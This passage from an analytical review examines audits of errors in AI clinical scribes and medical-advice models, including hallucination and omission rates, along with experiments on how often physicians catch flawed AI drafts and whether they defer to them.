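Most of these experiments grade short answers to questions, which makes abstention look safer than it would be in a note. Someone who is told "I don't know" can see that something is missing, but a model drafting a note can also leave out a doubtful statement without flagging it. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy indistinctly and the model has been told to include only what it is sure of, the draft may omit the allergy. An instruction against fabrication could therefore replace fabrications with omissions, which are harder for a reviewer to catch. A study that counts only fabrications would record this as an improvement.

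A deployer might get round this by adapting the status line to require an entry under every important heading, allowing "not stated" or "unclear in the recording", so that the gap stays visible. However, Sethi and colleagues tested their line on single values from a database, and a consultation has no fixed list of things it should contain.

A scribe's prompt is also likely to be long. It may specify headings, abbreviations, tone and billing language, so the instruction not to fabricate is one of many the model has to follow. In another of Eliav's experiments, five models wrote short essays under a growing number of rules, such as words to avoid and a required number of paragraphs. The models kept every rule in 59% to 94% of essays when there were 10 rules, but no model did so in more than 2% when there were 80. Some of that decline is arithmetic, since a model that keeps each rule 97% of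 the time, independently of the others, will keep all 80 only about 9% of the time. Eliav did not include a rule against fabrication, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have broken that one.

The choice of models limits the evidence further. Omar and colleagues and Hintsanen used models that have long been superseded, while Naboulsi and Moon used open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. De and Pavuluri and Eliav tested more recent systems, but the former gave them single sentences to assess and the latter asked them about an imaginary universe. None of these studies had a current frontier model draft long clinical notes with and without an instruction against fabrication. Researchers have refined prompts while auditing drafted notes, but they changed many things at once over several rounds, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one instruction.

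To test this directly, researchers would have a current model draft two notes from each recorded consultation, one with each prompt, and ask clinicians who don't know which prompt produced which note to count fabrications and omissions. The test would have to be large. If 2% of notes contained a serious fabrication and the instruction halved that, researchers comparing two separate sets of notes would need roughly 2,300 in each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same consultations for both prompts might reduce that number, but clinicians would still have to read thousands of notes closely enough to find the errors.

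## Audits of AI text: how often errors occur

The number of flawed drafts that get past reviewers depends partly on e, the share of drafts with an error that matters. Researchers estimate e with audits, comparing finished drafts with their sources and counting the errors. Reported error rates for AI scribes range from one sentence in 70 to nearly every note. Some scribes are better than others, but much of that gap comes from how the auditors counted.

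### Errors per sentence

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest sentence-by-sentence audit of AI notes so far. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, whose product drafts clinical notes. They had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock consultations in 18 rounds of 25 notes, changing the prompt or the software between rounds. Two doctors from a group of 50 compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

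A sentence in the note counted as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. A clinically relevant sentence in the transcript counted as an omission if the note left it out. Either kind of error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

The doctors marked 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) as hallucinations, and 84 of these (44%) as major. Asgari and colleagues classed 82 of the hallucinations as fabrications and 56 as negations, in which the note denied a relevant fact. In the rest, the model supplied a cause that nobody had stated or mixed up unrelated topics. The notes also omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions (17%) were major.

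Those percentages make omissions look a little over twice as common as hallucinations. But the average transcript had 110 sentences and the average note only 29. Per note, that makes 3.8 omitted sentences and 0.4 hallucinated ones, a ratio of nine to one. (The ratio may overstate the number of missing facts, because people often take several sentences to say one thing.)

Asgari and colleagues stress that an individual hallucination is more likely to be major than an individual omission. But there were more omissions overall, and major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84. A reviewer who checked every sentence perfectly but never looked for missing information would have missed more than three-quarters of the major errors.

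The averages also mix good systems with bad ones. In one round, the software broke the transcript into separate facts before writing the note, and the 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, over a quarter of the total for all 450 notes. A later prompt produced three hallucinations in 25 notes and no major omissions. Other clinics would probably get slightly worse results with that prompt, because the team compared successive prompts on the same consultations and may have fitted the wording to them. The 450 notes also appear to include 25 that clinicians wrote for comparison. For these reasons, and because GPT-4 is long out of date, the 1.47% doesn't describe any scribe that a hospital could buy today.

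### From sentences to notes

A doctor signs whole notes, and a rate that looks negligible for one sentence adds up over a page. If each sentence has probability s of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, the chance that a note of n sentences contains at least one is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

With s = 0.0147 and n = 30, the chance of at least one hallucination is 1 − 0.9853³⁰, or about 36%. For a 60-sentence note, it is 59%. If only major hallucinations count, s falls to 0.0065, and a 30-sentence note has an 18% chance of containing at least one. That is more than four times the 4% rate of flawed drafts in the earlier hospital example. For omissions, the same calculation over 110 transcript sentences gives a 98% chance of at least one per note and a 47% chance of at least one major omission.

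Errors probably aren't independent, because a muffled recording or a poor prompt can cause several in the same note. This clustering lowers the share of flawed notes. If no two hallucinations ever fell in the same note, 44% of notes would contain one, but if they always came three to a note, only about 14% would contain any. Clustering also gives a reviewer who finds one error a reason to read the rest of the note more carefully.

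### A census of three commercial scribes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three AI scribes that clinics use. They carried out the study at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, so they have a commercial interest in showing that AI notes need evaluating, but none of the scribes is theirs. They put 142 consultations through the scribes, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 notes. The consultations were UK primary-care recordings with actors as patients, simulated US clinic visits, and 40 scripts that the researchers wrote.

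Language models counted the errors. Claude Opus 5 read every note twelve times, looking for one kind of error on each of eleven passes and for anything else on the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then separately checked each of those 5,898 against the transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could defensibly do so. A third model settled disagreements.

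This left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total. The scribes had no access to patient records, and having it might have prevented some invented names, sexes and dates. Excluding those errors lowers the share of flawed notes to 24.8%. The share was 21% for one scribe and 40% and 42% for the other two, but these rates are not a fair ranking because the first scribe worked from transcripts and the others from audio.

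The 31.3% is close to the 36% calculated above, but mostly by coincidence. Fox and colleagues count omissions and wrong details as well as hallucinations, and they count an error only if an attempt to refute it fails.

The census allows a rough test of the assumption that errors occur independently. Several passes often found the same error, and Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings amount to about 265 distinct errors, or 0.47 per note. If these were scattered at random, they would affect about 37% of notes, which is not far above the observed share. Another way of grouping the duplicates gives 352 to 529 distinct errors, which would affect 46% to 61% of notes if scattered at random. The observed share is well below that range, which suggests that errors cluster a good deal if this second count is right.

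Clinicians checked only a small sample of the findings. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. The researchers had also mixed in 13 candidates that the models had rated as important and then rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. The models rejected 1,697 candidates of this kind, so they may have discarded many real errors. Alternatively, clinicians who are shown a flagged error may tend to agree with the flag. The two clinicians together rejected only one of 46 items, so their verdicts can't show which explanation is right.

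### One set of notes, four error rates

Fox and colleagues measured how much their result depended on their choice of standard. They had Claude Opus 5 judge the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes again, with a new instruction to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before the note entered the record, even if the error was minor or arguable. They also calculated the result using each model's strict verdicts alone.

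| Judge and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models plus a tie-breaker, reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, keep if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing one instruction raised the share of flawed notes from 28% to 97%, and changing the model under the strict instruction doubled the share. Nobody has an independent answer key to show which row is right, and the rows suit different purposes. The 97% figure is closer to what a hospital needs to estimate how much a careful doctor would correct. The strict figure is a better starting point for the release formula, which concerns errors that matter.

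However, the strict figure is probably too low. In the full census, the models upheld 32% of suspected wrong doses and 25% of suspected fabrications, but only 6% of suspected omissions and under 5% of cases in which the note seemed to record a plan or a possibility as fact. A judge can check a disputed dose against the transcript, but whether a missing fact belonged in the note is a matter of opinion, and a judge told to reject anything debatable will reject most such complaints.

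Error rates in audits by scribe companies depend just as much on what counts as an error and who checks. As the first section described, Augnito's group cut its hallucination rate to about a quarter by no longer counting reasonable inferences as hallucinations. Fox and colleagues cite another company's study, by Bergman and colleagues (2026), in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2% of the same notes. Either the clinicians missed most of the errors or the software raised many false alarms. Asking more clinicians may not settle which, because they often disagree. When ten clinicians in a separate study by Bergman's group judged whether flagged errors were genuine, their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

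### How large a share omissions make up

The share of errors that are omissions varies widely between audits. Fox and colleagues compare their census with several earlier audits, including one by Biro and colleagues (2025) at MedStar Health, a US hospital group. In that audit, medical residents read scripted consultations aloud to two commercial scribes and flagged the errors in the notes. Two reviewers sorted the 127 errors by type. Omissions made up 83% of one scribe's errors and 54% of the other's.

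Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Mayo Clinic Proceedings: Digital Health*, played 14 simulated visits to five scribe platforms and graded the notes against a list of what each case required. They found errors in 26.3% of note elements, and 76.3% of the errors were omissions. In the census by Fox and colleagues, omissions made up only 23.1% of the findings.

The strict instruction and the way the auditors searched explain part of this. Auditors notice missing facts more easily when they have a list of what the note should contain than when they read the note looking for mistakes. The rule about where a fact must appear also matters. Fox and colleagues sampled 40 of the omissions that their models had rejected and found that in 10 cases the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. If a fact can appear anywhere, a penicillin allergy under "social history" counts as recorded, although a doctor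 who looks under "allergies" won't find it.

An error type's share of all errors is also easy to misread as its rate. If a scribe makes eight omissions and eight fabrications in every ten notes, and an update removes six of the fabrications, omissions rise from 50% to 80% of errors even though the scribe leaves out as much as before. Results from different studies are much closer when auditors count the notes that contain omissions instead. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, and doctors who assessed their own AI drafts in a pilot by Taylor and colleagues (2026) reported them in 18%. The two studies' methods differ so much that this agreement could be luck.

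### Comparison with notes that people write

Doctors also make errors in their notes, and a high error rate for AI notes would matter less if the doctors' rate were just as high. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues, which found an average of about one error and four omissions per human-written note. In their own audit, Asgari and colleagues found 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions per AI note. But different people counted the errors in each study, and changing the standard can move the result for one set of notes from 28% to 97%, so a gap of this size between two studies means very little.

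A fair comparison of AI and human notes would have the same people score both by the same standard, for the same visits, without knowing which was which. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration have come closest to this. They gave recordings of five standardised primary-care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses. Thirty blinded raters then scored the notes. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), the human notes scored higher in all five cases. The AI notes did worse on accuracy, thoroughness, usefulness and organisation.

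These scores measure quality, so they don't show how many errors either group made. The rating scale also has problems. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency-department notes in which two ratings of the same note were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07). But random disagreement between raters would tend to hide a difference, and is unlikely to have favoured the human notes all five times.

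A better objection is that the clinicians wrote their notes for a study, not at the end of a full clinic, so the notes may have been better than usual. Also, no one reviewed the scribes' notes, whereas a hospital that buys a scribe replaces the doctor's note with a draft that a doctor has checked.

In comparisons by scribe companies, people seem to omit less than AI scribes do, but it is unclear whether they also hallucinate less. In one of Asgari's rounds, members of the company's clinical team wrote notes from the transcripts. Their notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. Palm and colleagues (2025), as reported by Fox and colleagues, found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes from the same visits. Some of that 20% may not be errors, because a doctor can write down something she saw or already knew that nobody said aloud.

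### The most dangerous errors

The largest group of findings in the census, 111 of the 618, concerns allergies and medication. One patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, and a scribe listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, and the scribe noted an allergy to aspirin. Aspirin is a standard emergency treatment for a suspected heart attack, and a doctor who trusted that note might withhold it.

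Two of the scribes reported physical examinations in ten consultations where none took place. During one telephone call, the doctor said that an examination would come next but wasn't possible. The note still included an examination section describing the rash. Such an error is dangerous because the next clinician will assume a colleague observed what the note describes, and may see no need to examine the patient.

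Notes that record plans as completed actions carry a similar risk. One patient still had to arrange an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) with reception, but the note listed it as done that day, so nobody reading it would have known to check that the ECG took place. In another case, the note recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. All three scribes made errors of this kind. Asgari and colleagues likewise found major hallucinations most often in the plan section of the note, where other staff look for instructions.

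Some errors are hard to notice because the words were spoken. A doctor proposed a thumb spica, a kind of splint, and immediately corrected this to a wrist brace, but two scribes recorded the thumb spica. A reviewer who vaguely remembers hearing the phrase could easily miss the error.

Fox and colleagues classed 476 of 617 findings as critical, meaning that they would plausibly change a clinical decision or affect safety. Both this grade and Asgari's "major" grade are predictions of harm. Neither audit could measure actual harm to patients, because both used mock or scripted consultations. An error in a draft injures someone only if the reviewer misses it, a later clinician relies on it, and no pharmacist, nurse or patient notices in time.

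Measuring actual harm would take a much larger study. If 18% of drafts contained a major hallucination, reviewers missed half of them, and one in a hundred of the missed ones led to an injury, there would be nine injuries in 10,000 visits. Patients also come to harm for many other reasons, so researchers would probably have to follow tens of thousands of visits, with and without a scribe, to detect the difference.

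### Errors in medical advice

When a model gives advice instead of writing a note, auditors can't check it against a transcript, so they need experts to decide what the advice should have contained. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built such a test in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) and expanded it in 2026. It uses 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford. The researchers listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in these cases, and three physicians rated each one on a scale from 1 to 9. An answer has the potential for severe harm if it recommends an action that all three considered severely harmful, or omits one that all three considered severely harmful to leave out.

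In one case, a patient with advanced skin cancer had reacted badly to an infusion of the drug nivolumab, and the doctor asked whether treatment could continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring the patient urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested cautiously trying nivolumab again, with other drugs to prevent a reaction.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools did best. Doing nothing could have caused such harm in 37% of cases, more than even the worst model's advice.

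Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. That share is somewhat inflated, because the grading software often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. A prompt that asked for complete recommendations improved the general-purpose models' scores. Still, an implied instruction is little use to a reader who takes the answer as a full list of what to do.

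*Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) treats 8.9% for GPT-5.5, the best of the widely used general models, and 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, the worst, as the rates at which chatbots give dangerous answers about health. That goes too far, because the questions were ones that doctors had found hard enough to send to a specialist. Wu and colleagues themselves warn that their rates don't measure how often events occur in real care. A model's answers to ordinary questions from patients could be safer, or riskier if the patient leaves out something that a doctor would have mentioned.

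The comparison between models and people differs for advice and for notes. Wu and colleagues gave 101 generalist physicians the same cases as the models and graded their plans in the same way. Even with an AI assistant, the physicians scored below the leading models working alone. This is a problem for a deployer who relies on a generalist to correct the model's advice, because the draft may be better than what the reviewer would have written.

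A separate test, *IatroBench* (2026), also found more harm from omissions than from wrong advice. All six models tested had some omission harm, with average scores from 0.79 to 2.28, while four scored below 0.5 for wrong advice. Llama 4 Maverick did worst on omissions and Opus did best, but a Claude Opus model did the grading, so Opus's first place is somewhat suspect.

*MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a test by the clinical software company Cortico, scores several newer models on how they triage synthetic patients. Claude Opus 5.5 scores highest with 73.5 points, but its lead over the next four models, including Claude Fable 5.1 (71.1) and GPT-6 Astra (68.8), is within the margin of error. The older GPT-5.2 scores 60.9 and Llama 4 Maverick 11.9. Newer models therefore seem safer, though the points can't be converted into a share of dangerous answers.

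AI models wrote the reference answers for this test, and some of those models are in the ranking. Cortico also left some cases out of the scores, and these turned out to be harder. Judged by the reference answers, 27.0% of the models' answers to the excluded cases were unsafe, compared with 14.8% for the included ones. The scores therefore understate how often the models give unsafe answers about complicated patients, for whom a doctor is especially likely to want a second opinion.

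## Experiments on reviewers: how many errors people miss

Audits estimate how many drafts are flawed. Researchers measure how many of those a reviewer catches by planting errors in drafts or picking drafts with known faults. In the most direct experiment, doctors missed about two-thirds of the flawed drafts. Most other studies measured whether wrong advice changes a doctor's own answer, and the effects ranged from large to none.

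### Four flawed replies among eighteen

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages before sending them. Four of the drafts each contained a serious error, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. One had a typo in a drug name, another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal complication of diabetes.

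According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix each error. Seven to nine sent each flawed draft unedited. Roughly four to eight physicians per draft therefore changed the text but left the error in, so an edit is poor evidence that a reviewer has checked the part that matters.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that only one physician corrected all four flawed drafts and that the average physician missed 66.6% of them. At that rate, the hospital in the earlier example would release about 27 of the 40 flawed drafts in every 1,000.

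Omissions do not seem to have been much harder to catch than false statements in this study. Fifteen of the 20 physicians missed the ketoacidosis, and the average implies about 13 misses for each of the other three errors. Physicians therefore caught the overlooked blood clot, also an omission, about as often as the typo and the outdated vaccine advice. With so few physicians and two errors of each kind, though, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

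All the physicians worked from drafts, so nobody knows how many would have missed the ketoacidosis without one. Some might have thought of a stomach virus themselves and written much the same reply. A doctor writing from scratch, however, would have had no misspelled drug name to copy. A miss rate from a study like this combines errors that the draft caused with errors that the doctor would have made anyway.

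Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Their opinion had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no serious error. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many good drafts made the physicians less vigilant. This explanation fits the research on automation complacency, but they did not test it, because they did not vary the share of flawed drafts.

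### How far edited replies follow the draft

Planting errors in drafts shows whether reviewers correct those errors. Researchers can also compare what doctors write on their own with what they send after editing an AI draft. In *The effect of using a large language model*, six radiation oncologists answered invented messages from cancer patients, then edited replies drafted by GPT-4. These drafts, discussed in the first section, posed a risk of severe harm in 7.1% of assessments and of death in 0.6%.

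The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. Two other physicians sorted the content of the replies into ten categories, such as education or an instruction to come in. The edited replies differed clearly from the oncologists' own, but not from the drafts (p = 0.81). A high p-value does not prove that two sets of texts are the same, but the word counts also suggest that the edited replies stayed close to the drafts. So does the agreement between oncologists, which rose from 0.10 for their own replies to 0.52 for the edited ones, where 1 is complete agreement.

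Some of this was reasonable. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, says the oncologists judged 58.3% of the drafts fit to send unedited. The drafts also explained more than a busy doctor would. However, they were less likely than the doctors' own replies to tell the patient to come in, urgently or otherwise, and most of the dangerous drafts got the urgency wrong. A doctor who only trims a few sentences from a draft could easily leave its lack of urgency uncorrected. The researchers compared categories of content, so their result measures how much the drafts influenced doctors, not how many errors doctors caught.

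*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) adds a comparison that Biro's study lacks. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote a reply from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third told the model what to change. Surgeons from another group then rated the replies without knowing how their colleagues had produced them.

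The surgeons who could directly edit the drafts changed only 34 of 144. They caught some plain errors. When a draft assured patients that no needle goes into the eye during surgery, one surgeon corrected it, and another told the model to remove the sentence. But they left advice unchanged when they disagreed with it only slightly. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he kept the draft's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong".

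The little time surgeons spent on some drafts may help explain this. They took 52 seconds on average to write a reply and 50 seconds to edit a draft. The saving came from the drafts they left unchanged, which took about 21 seconds each, calculated by subtraction. That is enough time to read 60 words, but hardly enough to look anything up.

Even so, the replies based on drafts were safer. Sharma and colleagues counted 14 harmful ratings for replies written from scratch, 7 for directly edited drafts and 5 for drafts changed by instruction. The unaided surgeons often wrote a single line, and one who was asked about rest after surgery told patients they could resume their daily activities, with no exceptions. Review that looks lax can still be safer than having surgeons write replies unaided, at least on routine questions that the model mostly gets right. This does not extend to the case of the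 child with ketoacidosis, where the danger came entirely from the draft's error.

### Wrong advice to trained physicians

Hospitals often propose training as the answer to careless review. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them, chosen at random, had access to the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

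Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored it on its list of possible diagnoses, its use of the evidence and its proposed next steps. The group with planted errors scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment (published 95% confidence interval 9.1 to 18.9). The interval in the preprint was slightly wider.

The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the mixture of correct and flawed advice. Similar arithmetic suggests that they still chose the right diagnosis in between 54% and 62% of the flawed cases, depending on whether one uses the adjusted difference. Wrong advice made physicians much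 less accurate, but many resisted it or never opened it. They also had more than 12 minutes per case, which few doctors can spend on a portal message.

The trial compares wrong advice with right advice and has no group that worked without advice. It therefore cannot show whether wrong recommendations led physicians away from diagnoses they would have reached alone, or only failed to provide the help that the other group received.

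Two other experiments included the missing comparison. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 novice medical students. Compared with no explanation, misleading AI explanations reduced the students' accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it. The students who read misleading explanations were also no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

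*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested doctors during simulated consultations, with the AI's suggestions sometimes visible and sometimes hidden. When the AI was wrong, the doctor's diagnosis matched its suggestion in 56.9% of cases if the doctor could see it and in 40.4% if not. The difference could be chance (P = .09). Doctors often made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its suggestion, so counting every match as deference would overstate the AI's influence more than threefold (56.9% instead of the 16.5-point difference).

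### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation

Qazi and colleagues attribute their result to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply that wrong information from a human colleague has the same effect, so the trial may show only that false information worsens doctors' reasoning. They argue that how closely doctors check a model should depend on how accurate it is relative to them. *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarises a related essay in which Rodman and Zwaan (2026) ask researchers to test whether a doctor and a model together reason better than the doctor alone.

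A simple case shows why relative accuracy matters. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model is right with probability a, the doctor is right with probability h, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the model is the one who is right is

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)].

When a model and a reviewer disagree and one of them is right, the model is more likely to be right if it is more accurate overall. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning, physicians without it 74% and physicians with access to it 76%. If those scores were probabilities of being right, the model would be right in about 80% of disagreements, and the physicians deferred to it too little, though nobody had told them whether it was more accurate than they were. In Qazi's treatment group, the model was right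 in only half of the cases. With a model that accurate, the same physicians would do better to trust their own judgment, since the model would be right in just 26% of disagreements.

This argument is a good criticism of the term "automation bias", because trusting a source that has usually been right is not a bias. It is less helpful as a rule for reviewers in life-safety settings, because it concerns averages. A doctor who sensibly defers to the better model will still pass its errors in the remaining 20% of disagreements, and one of those may be the message about the blood clot. Relative accuracy also changes from sentence to sentence. When a doctor checks a scribe's note, her memory is a far better source than the software for what she felt when she pressed on the patient's stomach, but the transcript may be more accurate about how many weeks he said the pain had lasted.

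A third trial arm would settle most of the dispute by giving physicians the same wrong recommendations, word for word, but attributing them to a human colleague. If these physicians scored as badly as those who thought the advice came from ChatGPT, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. If they scored clearly better, the AI label itself would be causing harm. Judging by the published interval, with 22 physicians in this arm, the trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point gap. A fourth arm without advice would show how much of the loss comes from wrong advice making physicians do worse than they would unaided.

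Why doctors miss errors matters to a deployer choosing a remedy, though it makes no difference to the patient who receives a wrong message. Warnings about AI, or the signals that *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested on 72 physicians, make most sense if doctors trust machines too much. If any plausible falsehood misleads them, whoever wrote it, they need better drafts or independent evidence to check against.

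### A wrong label and sixty patients

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would use evidence that an AI was wrong. The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, using a drug of unproven effect. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but these labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

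In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
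|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | – |
| Experiment 1, rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2, patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | – |
| Experiment 2, rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The first experiment could mislead even a careful doctor. The physicians gave the drug more often to patients labelled "highly sensitive", so about 65% of those patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. This difference appeared to support the label unless a physician compared only the treated patients in each group. It can't explain the error in the second experiment, where 70% of both groups recovered whatever the physicians did, and the physicians still rated the drug 20 points higher for the patients with the better label.

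In that second result, the AI label explains only the gap between the two groups. The physicians gave a useless drug a rating of 47 even for the patients it supposedly helped least. People commonly credit a treatment when most patients get better anyway, and Vinas and colleagues found the same in an earlier study of the general public.

Participants in that earlier study also followed the wrong labels, although the instructions did not attribute the labels to an AI. This weakly favours Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu in the dispute over automation bias, because the two studies differ in their participants as well as in the wording of their instructions. In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable, or who liked AI more in general, did not give noticeably more weight to its labels.

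The system in this study gave a two-word label, which is very different from a drafted note. Vinas and colleagues also concede that deference may have been sensible for doctors who knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think the system was untested. The difficulty of learning from outcomes still applies to review. These physicians saw 60 results within minutes and did not correct their view, whereas a doctor who signs a flawed draft may never hear what happened.

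### Reviewers who keep their own judgement

Some studies found little or no sign that doctors copy an AI. The largest, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), is a randomised trial at two hospitals in western China. Before patients saw a specialist, a chatbot interviewed them and wrote a referral report with a medical history, likely diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial included 111 specialists and 2,069 patients, and about a third of the patients did not use the chatbot.

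If specialists had copied from the reports, their notes on those patients should have looked different from their other notes. Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two sets of notes apart, and it did little better than chance. They also compared histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests and treatment plans separately, and found no significant difference in any.

This is good evidence against wholesale copying in a real clinic, but weaker evidence on whether the specialists would have caught an error. The reports contained no planted errors, and they conflicted with the specialists' notes in at most 5.7% of the cases compared. A specialist who adopted a wrong diagnosis from one report in a hundred would hardly affect a test on the notes as a whole. The task also differed from the oncologists', who had a finished reply and only needed to decide what to change. The specialists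 spent about 15 seconds on each report, then talked to the patient and wrote their own note.

Clinicians can also trust an AI too little. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* tested a model that checked clinicians' documentation and raised a red alert for anything it classified as wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and considered 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians fully followed 19.5%, and the experts judged their decisions unjustified in 71.6% of the encounters. Here the AI was reviewing the clinician's text, rather than the reverse. People may simply be slow to change existing text, whoever wrote it, although no experiment described here tested that directly.

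Expertise seems to offer some protection. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which wrong AI advice with a fluent explanation lowered lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. In an older study, from before doctors used language models, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong instead of right, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Sánchez treats simulated readings of this kind as grounds for further research, not as proof. The radiologists were also judging a score for an image, which is quicker than checking a page of prose.

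Experience helps doctors catch errors only when it is relevant to the case. The physicians in the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues had practised for 13 years on average, but their experience did not help them with a disease they had never encountered.

### Gains on average, errors all the same

Pooled results look much more favourable to human review than Biro's. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* summarises a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) by Vaccaro and colleagues, covering 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. It reports that people with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of the studies, but did slightly worse on average than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* includes an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which similarly found that AI helped clinicians, especially junior ones, but that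 the teams rarely combined the strengths of both. An August 2026 essay in JAMA, reported by Medical Economics, goes further and suggests that AI alone may come to outperform physicians who use it.

There is little evidence on language models in particular. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies comparing clinicians with and without a model, and could pool only two or three for any one outcome. Scores for diagnosis and management rose by 4.88 percentage points with the model's help, but a new study's result would be expected to fall anywhere between a loss of 32 points and a gain of 41. Diagnostic accuracy did not improve significantly, and clinicians saved no time overall. Documentation quality improved, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%.

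Gains are larger when the cases are hard and the model's suggestions are good. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed 40 cases, saw the AI's suggestions and tried again. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. A second attempt at the same cases on the same day would probably have raised accuracy a little even without AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

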